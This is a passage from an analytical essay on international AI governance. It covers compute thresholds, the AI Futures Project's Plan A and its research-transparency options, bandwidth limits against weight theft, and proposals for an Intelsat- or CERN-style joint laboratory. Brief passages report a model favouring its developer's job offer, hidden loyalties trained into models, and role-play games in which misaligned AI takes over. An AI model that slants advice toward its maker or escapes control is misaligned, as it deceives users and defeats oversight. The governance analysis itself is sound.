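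The limit in the MIRI draft is a hundred times lower than 10²⁶, so it would probably still catch the leading models of 2026, but it would not stay adequate for long. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² operations, the level at which monitoring begins, could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today. For this reason, they want to restrict research as well as chips, and to let their technical body lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, for 30 days before the Executive Council has to approve the change.

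Lower thresholds require inspectors to find smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. On their assumptions about chip speed, 10,000 H100s would need about four months to carry out 10²⁶ operations, and 1,000 would need more than three years. But if better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a dangerous model tenfold, to 10²⁵ operations, 1,000 H100s could train it in about four months, and governments may not be able to find a cluster that small.

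These figures understate what a covert project would need, because they cover only a single successful training run. Developers also use chips for experiments, failed runs and running the finished model, and McCandlish still calls computing an important foundation of AI research. A hidden team would also have to know the methods behind such efficient training, and some of those methods may be of little use to a small project. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements bring small gains, or even losses, in small training runs and are worthwhile only in large ones. That would hold back a project with a few dozen chips more than one with several thousand.

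The disclosure poses the biggest problem for Plan A. backslashN argues that the plan can safely make algorithms public only while every cluster large enough to exploit them is supervised, and that this may soon stop being the case, or already has. The AI Futures Project could reply that it is concerned with AI far more advanced than today's models, which would presumably take more computing power to build, but each published efficiency improvement reduces the amount needed.

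The second disclosure, about the pace of progress, came in November, when OpenAI published the perplexity of 13 of its models, measured before the later stages of training. Lower perplexity means better prediction. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times faster.

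Inspectors would need to know why the curve steepened. A chip register would have warned them of the change if OpenAI had simply used more chips, but it would have shown little sign of better methods. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests an ordinary explanation that involves both. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training, then fixed the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once, using computing power that was already available. On this reading, the steep part of the curve is a period of catching up and will not last.

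Broader measures partly support the cautious view. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the Epoch Capabilities Index and a second index show no such break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. The data also come from one company and cover less than a year of faster progress, so they do not show that a covert project could now advance seven times as fast. Even so, they show that if an agency reviewed its thresholds once a year, those thresholds could be badly out of date by the next review.

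McCandlish wants regulators to look at what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of training runs. Perplexity alone would not be enough because, as Kaplan notes, it leaves out what models learn in later training. An agency could combine several tests for declared projects and update them as the technology changed. But it cannot test a model it does not know exists, so to find undeclared projects it would still have to decide how small a cluster is worth looking for, and keep lowering that figure as algorithms improve.

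## Opening the research inside frontier laboratories to outsiders

Inspectors who track chips can find out how much computing power a developer has and roughly how the developer uses it. They learn much less about whether a new training method is safe, or what values a company is training into its models. Plan A would therefore combine chip accounting with a more radical demand that the United States, China and other countries open their AI research to each other and then discuss what to ban. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* quotes the plan's summary of the procedure: "if we don't like something someone is doing, we'll talk about it".

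### A recommendation written as a scenario

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The plan is a recommendation written as a year-by-year story in which the American government makes the choices the authors favour. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan has six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen.

In the story, companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030, but in 2029 the United States and China make a deal and halt AI development for about six months while they install monitoring equipment. Development then resumes cautiously. By the mid-2030s AI is as good as the top human experts in almost every field, and the two countries pause again until researchers know how to control anything more capable. Superintelligence arrives in 2040.

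Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The first is to buy time by banning companies from letting AI automate AI research as fast as it can. The second is total research transparency, which would make nearly all frontier research public. The third is to spread AI widely, so that companies in several countries reach a similar level. Kokotajlo expects this to follow from the first two.

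The fourth principle is that countries should be able to undo the progress if the deal collapses. Chips would keep accumulating during a slowdown. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times more computing power might make AI research about three times faster, and a hundred times more might make it ten times faster. A deal that failed after several years could therefore lead to a faster race than the one it had stopped. To prevent this, the United States and China would each hold kill switches for the other's new data centres. A low-tech version is for the United States to build its new data centres in Mongolia and China to build its own in Canada, where the rival country could easily seize them.

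Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could check what those companies were doing, but there would be no global regulator. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to ban. One of the plan's authors replied in the comments that they had debated how much structure to impose, and thought that research transparency and the threat to destroy chips would be a significant improvement even if countries had to settle everything else case by case. So if Chinese officials disliked a training run in California, they could complain, make threats or offer something in return, but there would be no agreed rule for deciding whether the run had to stop.

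The authors do not expect governments to adopt the plan. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that their estimates of the chance of Plan A "or something like it" range from about 5% to 20%. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman reports a lower range of 3% to 15%. He also reports that the authors see a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. By August, after the attack on Hugging Face, Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18%. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt it.

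Friedman complains that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. This is a fair criticism of the story, which starts with a president who wants the deal. Kokotajlo answered in Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that will probably not listen. He now thinks, however, that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it, because China would take the offer more seriously from a country that had already accepted some of the burden.

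### Four options for who sees the research

The AI Futures Project considered four ways of handling research under an international deal and wanted each to meet three conditions. The American and Chinese governments must be able to check compliance without trusting each other. Model weights must be safe even from a hostile state's hackers. The public must keep its access to frontier models, because people learn more from using a model than from reading a summary of its test results.

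Plan A recommends *total research transparency*. The public would see nearly all the algorithms, code and documentation from every frontier project, almost as soon as the researchers did. Weights, much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay inside the data centres.

Under *filtered transparency*, researchers would work at a guarded site that houses the chips. American and Chinese auditors would also work there and write reports, which could become public once both sides had removed sensitive parts and approved them. The AI Futures Project expects most leaks to come from the researchers, because they could go home and an algorithm is often simple enough to memorise.

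*Algorithmic security* tries to close that gap by keeping researchers and auditors on site and barring them from communicating with anyone outside. Even written reports would be too risky, since someone could hide pieces of a model's weights in the text. Only finished models would leave, to run in other secure data centres. The governments and the public would have to trust the auditors almost completely, because they would have no information to check the auditors' judgement against.

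The last option, which the AI Futures Project calls *shut it all down*, is a ban on AI research that needs large amounts of computing power. Inspectors would check declarations and visit sites, much as they would under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, but they would not need to see any algorithms. This option belongs to Plan S rather than Plan A, because Plan A depends on continued development.

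| Option | Who sees what | New training runs | Share of algorithms that would leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | The public sees nearly all research; nobody can directly view the weights | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site see the research; the public may get edited reports | Yes | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Only researchers and auditors confined to the site see the research | Yes | About 14% |
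| Ban on large-scale research | Inspectors see chips and declarations | No | Not applicable |

The AI Futures Project estimates that only 67% of algorithms would leak when developers publish nearly everything. It counts better training data as part of algorithmic progress, and much of that data would remain secret. Some other improvements are hard to pass on, such as software designed around particular chips. The estimates are very rough, and the AI Futures Project admits that its staff are not security experts.

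If the figures are about right, filtered transparency gives up most of the public scrutiny and still leaks about 70% as much as full publication does. Secrecy improves substantially only when researchers cannot leave, and few would accept that for long. The choice depends mainly on whether a government fears covert projects or bad regulation more. The AI Futures Project fears bad regulation more, so it accepts the leaks.

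### How information would leave a data centre

Under total research transparency, there would be two kinds of data centre. *Inference data centres* would run finished models for customers. Anyone could send in a request, but only answers from approved models could come out, which would keep the weights inside. Most use would stay about as private as it is now. Operators would record riskier work, such as robot design or research relevant to engineered pandemics, and guards would carry the records to the research sites for safety researchers to study.

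Companies run experiments and train new models in *research data centres*. They would still own these centres but would house them on shared campuses, where American and Chinese auditors would make sure that each centre logged its activity. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that auditors from countries such as Singapore and Switzerland might also work there. AI systems that do AI research would have to run on these campuses, under special controls.

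The logs go into two internal databases. The closed one holds the weights, some of the training data, some of the settings for training runs, and activations (the numbers a model computes as it works). No human, including the company's own staff, can look at it directly. The open one holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. People outside the campus cannot browse it, but they can ask for anything in it. A third database, the public record, contains a copy of everything that enters or leaves the campus, and anyone can read it for free.

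A university researcher who suspects that a company is training its chatbot to praise the company's products could buy computing time on the campus and tell an AI there to search the open internal database for evidence. The AI would write a short report, and the researcher would bid in an auction for a share of the outgoing connection to send it out. A copy would go into the public record, where regulators, journalists and the company's rivals could read it. Outsiders could also run experiments on a partly trained model, with the same access as the company's own researchers.

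The outgoing connection is deliberately slow. The AI Futures Project would limit it to about 1 megabyte a second for the whole campus. A long written report might take up a tenth of a megabyte, so it would leave in a tenth of a second, and 100 megabytes of code would take less than two minutes. Weights are far larger. For a model whose weights take up one terabyte, or a million megabytes, the sum is:

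1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 1 megabyte per second = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

A thief would need the entire connection throughout that time. With 1% of the connection's capacity, the theft would take more than three years. The limit therefore lets methods out almost immediately but makes smuggling out a model very slow.

It is only one layer of defence, because a smaller or compressed model would take less time to move out. It also does not cover the route used to send finished models to the inference data centres. That route has to be fast, so it would need separate protection.

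### What outsiders could do with the research

The AI Futures Project considers better rules the most important benefit of openness. Officials who regulate frontier AI today must get most of their technical advice from the companies they regulate, because few other people have seen the evidence. Letting rival companies inspect each other's work would help, since each would readily report a competitor's mistakes, but all of them might oppose a rule that restricted the whole industry. If the evidence were public, academics and non-profits could write their own assessments, and courts could examine whether a regulator had treated companies fairly.

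METR's experience of writing questionnaires and negotiating redactions shows why an evaluator might want this openness. Planned Obsolescence adds that enforcement would become simpler. Rules would not have to close every loophole if many experts, including a developer's competitors, could see when the developer was breaking the spirit of an agreement. A company planning to cheat would also find it hard to predict what thousands of strangers might look for in its logs.

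Plan A would allow more people to do safety research. Only the minority of experts who work at frontier companies can now study the newest models closely. Under the plan, anyone who could pay for computing time could run experiments on these models, and everyone could read the results.

Public logs would also help people detect hidden loyalties, which are aims that a company or government secretly trains into a model. A chatbot with 100 million users could affect an election by slightly favouring one candidate. Kokotajlo described an experiment in which Claude advised people choosing between a better-paid job and one they cared about more. Claude was more likely to recommend the better-paid job when Anthropic was offering it than when OpenAI was. Outsiders can currently measure this bias but cannot tell whether it was deliberate. With the training records, they could look for the cause.

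However, they might not find it. In the discussion below *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, one of the plan's authors acknowledged that most of the training data would be in the closed database, where only AI systems could examine it fully. A commenter said they would rather audit a model today using its weights than its data and code, because researchers have more techniques for studying weights. Access to partly trained models would answer some of this objection, but the activations that many of those techniques rely on would also be in the closed database.

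The AI Futures Project has a little evidence from role-playing games in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. In roughly ten of about 100 games, the United States and China wanted something like Plan A from the start, and these games went much better on average. In one that went badly, the two governments restricted computing but did not open up the research. Few people could work with the advanced models, so safety research had made little progress after several years. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo thinks something similar happened in another game. These results show how a deal might fail, but they are weak evidence that transparency would save it, because there were so few games and the group that wrote the plan ran them.

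### The costs its authors admit

The most serious risk is that covert projects could read the published methods. The AI Futures Project does not think anyone can keep algorithms secret from a determined state for long. Its main defence is for regulators to limit research into better methods, so that there are fewer to steal, and to let most progress come from larger training runs, which a project with few chips could not copy. A government that regretted publishing a method could not take it back from other countries.

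Transparency might also discourage some useful research. A company that tests its model for dishonesty may get an embarrassing result, and under Plan A it could not keep that result private. The AI Futures Project worries that companies would run fewer of these tests and put on "safety theater" instead. With filtered transparency, only auditors and perhaps other companies would see the result.

Leading AI companies would oppose total research transparency because they would lose much of their advantage over competitors, and many American officials would dislike giving China so much information. Kokotajlo accepts that companies would never do this voluntarily and says governments would have to make them. He thinks it is probably the least likely part of the plan.

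### Intellectual property and investment

Séb Krier, whom *From "Shoggoth Lipstick" to "Sand God Swarm"* describes as Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy, published nine objections to Plan A. The plan would require Krier's employer to publish its algorithms, but several of the objections are strong regardless. The AI Futures Project responded angrily and accused Krier of misrepresenting the plan. After readers complained, it softened the tone of its response and withdrew two accusations.

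Krier argues that Plan A would weaken property rights and that "compulsory disclosure will damage incentives" to invent better algorithms. A company has less reason to spend heavily on research if its rivals get the results the same day. The AI Futures Project agrees but regards this effect as "a feature, not a bug", because it wants slower algorithmic progress and expects sharing to remove much of the reward for racing ahead.

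It also accepts that companies' profits would fall dramatically in the short run compared with no intervention. Companies would still have a reason to build data centres and sell access to their models, because they would keep their weights and much of their training data, and a rival could not offer the same model without paying for its own training run. But they would have much less reason to look for new methods, including methods that make AI safer or cheaper to run, and the reply does not explain who would pay for those.

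Krier also doubts that the public would gain much from seeing algorithms, because computing power has become relatively more important to AI progress. Anthropic's disclosure in December that many of its recent gains came from better algorithms is evidence against this. If algorithms matter that much, publishing them would reveal more, but it would also harm the companies more and help covert projects more.

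Krier also complains that the plan is presented as close to mandatory open source, even though it would ban companies from releasing weights. The AI Futures Project replies that the main benefit of open source is that users can inspect what they are using, and that code and training data are easier to inspect than weights. Releasing weights would also be riskier, because removing the safeguards from a finished model takes far less computing than training a new one from published code.

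### The American lead and the power of the state

Planned Obsolescence supports total research transparency but concedes that the United States would willingly give up a huge part of its lead over China, which Kokotajlo puts at around six months. If both countries had the same methods, the United States' main advantage would be its much larger stock of chips. Kokotajlo says it would keep its lead in computing throughout Plan A. Planned Obsolescence is less sure, because the plan would also regulate competition over computing, which would probably shrink that lead.

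An American president would therefore have to believe that slowing down safely was worth more than staying ahead. The AI Futures Project tries to make this easier by proposing that, in return, the United States would see everything Chinese developers do. This access would be most valuable if China is close behind or might overtake, and less so if the American lead is secure.

Krier doubts that China would agree. The authors imagine the public in both countries watching what regulators do, and Krier asks whether they know how the Chinese state works. They reply that China is losing under current conditions and will come to see this as AI improves. That explains why China might want a deal, but not why it would want this much openness. Foreign auditors could confirm that the logs from Chinese data centres were complete, but they could not make Chinese officials explain in public why they had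 approved one training run and blocked another.

Krier's other main worry is the power of governments. Plan A involves devices that record data-centre traffic and the power to shut down most of the computing used for training, and he fears that a repressive government could misuse both. He thinks Plan A concentrates on abuse by companies, and that its system is designed to catch countries that break the deal, not officials who abuse it. The AI Futures Project answers that the American government can already look inside data centres, take control of companies under emergency laws and block exports of their models. Publishing the logs would let everyone else see what the government sees.

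The reply is right that public logs would make secret abuse harder, but it understates how much power a government would gain. One commenter noted that a president who uses emergency powers against a company loses political support and might lose in court. Under Plan A, officials would already have monitoring equipment installed and a treaty requiring them to use it. An author later accepted that the plan involves governments more than they are now, and that this is a drawback for anyone who expects them to misuse the power.

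### Settling for auditors

Plan A could go ahead without total research transparency, but Kokotajlo and some of his co-authors disagree about how much would be lost. Those co-authors thought total transparency would be nice to have but that more ordinary auditing would probably be enough. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he does not trust ordinary auditors, who might be corrupt, might miss things and could not discuss what they saw with outside experts. He would still be very happy with several independent auditors who could check a company's answers against the underlying records.

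Planned Obsolescence expects governments to end up with a system like this and describes METR's work as a prototype for it. METR depends on companies to give it access, whereas auditors under an international agreement would have a right to it.

An international organisation would have a clearer job under filtered transparency than under full publication, because somebody would have to choose the auditors, pay them and decide what to remove from their reports. Under full publication, anyone could do the analysis. The AI Futures Project proposes that the American and Chinese governments both approve each report, which would let either one keep a danger on its own territory out of the public version. An organisation with auditors from other countries could avoid this, but only if the two governments gave up their veto when they let it in.

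## An internationally owned AI laboratory

Plans like these need auditors because companies would still own the research. Governments could instead develop advanced AI in one institution that they jointly fund and control.

Advocates often call an internationally owned AI laboratory a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, but they use the name for different things. Belfield distinguishes a general "CERN for AI" from a "CERN for AI for Good" and a "CERN for AI Safety". A laboratory for safety research, like the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues sketched, would mostly study models that others had built, so it could admit almost any country and publish most of its findings. A laboratory meant to give countries without frontier firms access to AI, like the Frontier AI Collaborative, would have to offer models worth using, but they would not need to be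 better than OpenAI's.

Building the world's most advanced AI system is a much bigger undertaking for an international laboratory than shared safety research. The laboratory has to outspend the companies or absorb them, and it cannot admit everyone or publish everything if its models are as dangerous as its founders fear. A government that would gladly fund shared safety research may well refuse to put its best companies to work for a body that builds superintelligence.

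### How CERN and Intelsat worked

Twelve countries founded CERN. Delegates from nine signed its convention in Paris on 1 July 1953, according to CERN, and the other three said they would sign shortly. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires members to pay in proportion to their national income but gives each one vote. CERN may not do military work, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. New countries can join only if every existing member agrees.

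CERN's founding countries pooled their money because particle accelerators had become too expensive for universities and then for small countries. Belfield sees the same thing happening with the computing clusters that train frontier AI, but also notes a "serious disanalogy". Particle physics has few military uses, so even adversaries could work on it together, whereas frontier AI may be a vital strategic asset. If the laboratory adopted CERN's publication rule, everyone would have its methods, including an isolated project. The United States would also be unlikely to accept one vote among twelve while supplying most of the chips and companies.

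Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites, gave the United States much more control. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how it worked. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964. Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites. They received a return on their investment and free access to all of Intelsat's inventions and technical data. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology.

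Votes depended on use, so the United States, which made the most international telephone calls, started with 60.1% of the votes. The rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% on top of the American votes, so some Europeans had to agree. For budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans alone could delay these decisions but not block them for good. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

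Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, covered every continent by 1969 and kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade. In 1973 a permanent agreement capped the American vote at 40%, and COMSAT began to hand over management. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

Two parts of Intelsat's history should worry anyone who wants to copy it for AI. Armed forces built their own satellite systems, so Intelsat never had a monopoly on the uses that mattered most for security. The United States also accepted a smaller vote later because it expected its technological lead to shrink. Forethought points out that it may be less willing to do so if its lead in AI is growing.

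### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model. It is a work-in-progress note, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. The project would build AGI and eventually superintelligence. The note defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can.

The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with each other, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. Taiwan makes most of the advanced processors but would not be a founder, because leaving it out makes China more likely to join. China and Taiwan could both buy in later as ordinary members, Taiwan under the name "Chinese Taipei". Forethought admits that this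 arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population but thinks it may be the only version the United States would accept.

| Holder | Share of the project | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Invest in proportion |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% | Sold in stages; only countries can vote |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Half split equally, half by population |

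Votes would depend on ownership share, so the United States could make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

The second condition is easy to overlook, but the allies' influence may depend on it. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the note, leaves it out and asks only for two-thirds of the votes. Suppose companies bought the whole 23% that is for sale. Their shares carry no votes, and if the count ignored them, the United States would hold:

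52 ÷ (100 − 23) = 67.5% of the votes

This is just over two-thirds, so the United States could take even the major decisions without the support of any ally. A real treaty would have to prevent this.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the research, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. It would own the resulting models and inventions, and members would receive profits in proportion to their investment. The draft's list of benefits does not include the free access to technical data that Intelsat's members had.

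In return, members would promise not to train models with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved. Approval would require oversight to check that the model was not learning to automate AI research. The promise is meant to give the project a monopoly on AGI, but the limit now looks far too high. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 models were trained with less than a tenth of that amount, so a company could do much frontier work without approval. The project could change the limit, and would probably have to lower it before starting work.

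Several of the safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking over. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought suspects the US government would refuse this, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

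The model weights would be encrypted and each founder would hold a part, though Forethought proposes this split only "if technically feasible". One suitable method is Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces so that a set number of them can rebuild it and fewer reveal nothing. Six of the nine founders would have to combine their pieces. This protects a stored copy quite well, but the chips have to work with the weights whenever somebody uses the model, so the founders would also have to trust whoever ran the chips.

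### Why the United States might join

On these terms the United States would keep control of most decisions while other countries paid part of the bill. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The project could also attract foreign researchers who would otherwise be nervous about helping one country dominate the rest, and American researchers who distrusted their president might be more willing to join. Foreign suppliers could promise the project their newest chips first, or even exclusively.

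Allies could also apply pressure by threatening to act. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that make advanced chips, and several countries could start an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European company that took on Boeing. Forethought concedes that many of these threats are far from what governments would do today. It thinks they become more believable if leaders expect AI to start improving itself very rapidly, because a country left out would then risk losing all its power. In January, Forethought thought American leaders were more likely to see AI as important in the way that electricity was, in which case the main attraction would be sharing costs.

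In September the United States told the Security Council that it opposed any new global governance structure. A body in which it holds the majority would be a different proposal from a UN agency, but nothing suggests that the United States is seeking one. The note's author has also become more hesitant about the idea, partly because companies may have good commercial reasons to work out how to make AI do what its developers intend.

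### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield also wants the United States to lead but would give its allies less formal power. The members would be liberal democracies such as the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, France, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which is not a member in Forethought's plan. Companies would also be partners, including Nvidia, TSMC, ASML, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Belfield would exclude China, considering a joint project between it and the United States neither feasible nor desirable because of the military stakes and the risk of espionage.

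The model for this partnership is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. Allies joined that programme in three tiers, and a country's tier determined how much technology it received, which contracts its companies could bid for and how soon it got the aircraft. Belfield acknowledges that the programme is notorious for running late and over budget.

Members would share the cost. East Asia would supply chips, Britain and Canada talent, and France or Scandinavia cheap electricity. The computing clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security services. Every member would get some use of the finished model, either remotely or through licensed organisations that held a copy of the weights in each country. Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions after notifying and consulting the other members, who could object or leave.

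The partnership would begin with a pilot, in which governments would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one cluster and train one frontier model under strict safety testing. If the pilot went well, they would scale up and later absorb the remaining private and national projects, perhaps by reserving the best chips for the partnership. Agreements with adversaries would come after these steps.

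Belfield ranks this plan against private and national projects on seven qualities. It comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy. It comes second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. These are one researcher's judgements, and some of them depend on allies having more influence than the plan gives them. For example, Belfield argues that an adversary would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because it would be hard to persuade so many allies and companies in secret. That argument is much weaker if the American government can act without their consent.

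The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is an unhappy precedent for consultation without a vote. Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists, but the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war.

### Whether a joint laboratory ends isolation

A joint laboratory ends isolation among its members, at least partly. Companies that now hide their methods from each other would work for the same project, and member governments would know when a large training run was about to start. Belfield notes that partners would have to tell each other how long a run would last and how much computing power and what data it would use. A purely national project could hide this more easily.

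From outside, the same laboratory could be the largest isolated project in the world. Under Forethought's plan, it would aim to be decisively ahead of everyone else, might have the only supply of the best chips, and would keep its weights under very strong security. Countries that trained large models without permission would lose all AI-related trade. The Chinese government might reasonably see this as an attempt by its rivals to reach superintelligence first. It would know the project existed but have little idea how close it was to success.

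China could join Forethought's version. Countries that stay out but respect the limit would receive profits, remote access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The profits and access have some value from the start. The promise is worth less, because a country without superintelligence could do little if members that had it broke the promise.

### One Western project or several

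Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single Western project with several competing ones. It examines the effects on racing, security and the concentration of power, and finds a clear direction for only some of these effects.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can also compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies. A merger would also end some useful competition, in which rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible.

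A merged project could help or hurt the West in its race with China. Combining all Western chips might give the West a longer lead, which would let the project stop for several months when its AI becomes dangerous. But the project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own developers, stealing more or blockading Taiwan. If leaders justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would also find it harder to slow down when slowing down was most valuable, even with a comfortable lead.

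Power would certainly become more concentrated. Customers could no longer turn to a competitor, so the project would have less reason to sell its best systems widely or cheaply. The project would also be closer to the American government than any one of several companies could be. Fewer independent experts would be able to discover that someone had trained a secret loyalty into the AI, which would make a coup easier. The project could have rules against this, but Forethought asks what would stop it from ignoring them once it was powerful enough.

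A single project has fewer systems to secure than separate companies do, and more money and government help to do it. It is also a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies had. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep model weights from less skilled thieves than from China, which has the most skill and would have an even stronger motive to steal them.

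It tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power. It lists several ways this conclusion could be wrong, including that governments may prove unable to regulate competing companies and that only a single project may be able to keep its weights safe. The events of 2026 give some support to the first worry, since the main limits on American developers are still ones they chose themselves.

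Forethought's 2026 note tentatively favours an international project over the feasible alternatives. This does not contradict the earlier note, which compares one project with several and does not assume that many countries own the single project. Shared ownership makes it harder for one president to seize control, provided that the other owners have real vetoes. But it does not bring back competing projects, so outside experts would still find it harder to check the project's work.

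### Conditions that change the answer

The race with China depends most on whether China is a member. If China were a full member and could see the research, neither side would have much reason to race the other, but each would worry about spies and about the other leaving with everything it had learned. It may be more realistic for China to stay outside and receive regular information. The partnership could notify China of large training runs and send it edited safety results, as Belfield suggests, and the international inspection agency in Belfield's other proposal could oversee the partnership. This would reduce the fear of a surprise, but it would not help China keep up, so China would still have a reason to build its own system.

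Publication matters more for the concentration of power. If the laboratory published its test results, its safety research and the values it meant to train into its models, experts in other countries could at least argue with its decisions. It could publish all of these without releasing weights or efficient training methods. But some outsiders would need to work inside the laboratory to look for hidden loyalties.

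Forethought suggests limiting the laboratory to initial training and safety testing, and requiring it to share models close to the frontier with many companies. These companies would adapt the models and sell access, so customers would again have a choice of supplier. Alternatively, governments could leave development with several companies and require a central body's approval before anyone trained a much more capable model. This would keep competitors who can check each other, and it would not need a trillion dollars of public money.

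A closed laboratory with an American majority and no Chinese access looks worse than several well-supervised companies, because it concentrates power and does little to calm the race. The comparison becomes much closer if the other founders have real vetoes, the laboratory publishes its tests and many companies sell its models.

### Europe's laboratory

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland joined the European Commission in launching the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), the closest thing to a CERN for AI that governments have launched so far. According to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, EFAI combines public computing power with private investment to create a research laboratory.

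The laboratory will be a non-profit. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that private partners have announced an initial €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion. The larger figure may include the value of the public computing time. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027.

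Telecompaper describes EFAI's subject as frontier AI models. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary written by AI agents, describes it more specifically as open research on new kinds of AI architecture, such as models of the physical world, with 100 million hours of chip time a year. That is enough to run about 11,400 chips continuously. If they were H100s running at the speeds usual in real training, they would need a little over eight months to carry out 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took. At the faster speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, they would need about three and a half months. EFAI could therefore train a serious model, but only by giving up its experiments for much of the year, and it would have to work out for itself the efficient methods that Anthropic keeps private.

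This is a small sum for frontier AI. In 2024 Belfield cited reports that the Commission was considering proposals, explicitly inspired by CERN, to spend about €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. The EU has a larger plan for computing centres, but these would be shared machines, not a joint laboratory. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the call was for €30 billion, of which only about €1 billion was committed, and that the chips would still be American.

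EFAI's founders mainly want Europe to depend less on American and Chinese technology, as Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) explains. EFAI is more like CERN than like Intelsat for AGI or Belfield's partnership, because it plans open research and claims no monopoly.

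## Whether shared research leaves an isolated superintelligence project behind

If EFAI publishes its research as planned, even a project that shares nothing can read it for free. Some supporters of openness still expect such a project to fall behind. They have three reasons, and each calls for a different kind of openness.

The *pooling argument* is that groups who share their results progress faster than a group that works alone. The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz made this argument about military technology. The *incentive argument* is that a developer has little reason to chase a breakthrough if its competitors will get the result too. The AI Futures Project uses it to defend total research transparency. The *exposure argument* is that a secret project stands out once everyone else works in the open. The physicist Niels Bohr made this argument about nuclear weapons, and Daniel Kokotajlo of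 the AI Futures Project has applied similar reasoning to AI.

### Bohr's open world

After Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943, the British government told him about the secret atomic bomb project. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) reproduces parts of the memoranda he wrote over the following years. In the earliest, which he gave President Roosevelt in 1944, he warned of a "competition prepared in secrecy". To prevent it, countries would have to exchange information and be open about their industry, including their military preparations, which Bohr thought they would hardly consider without a guarantee of common security.

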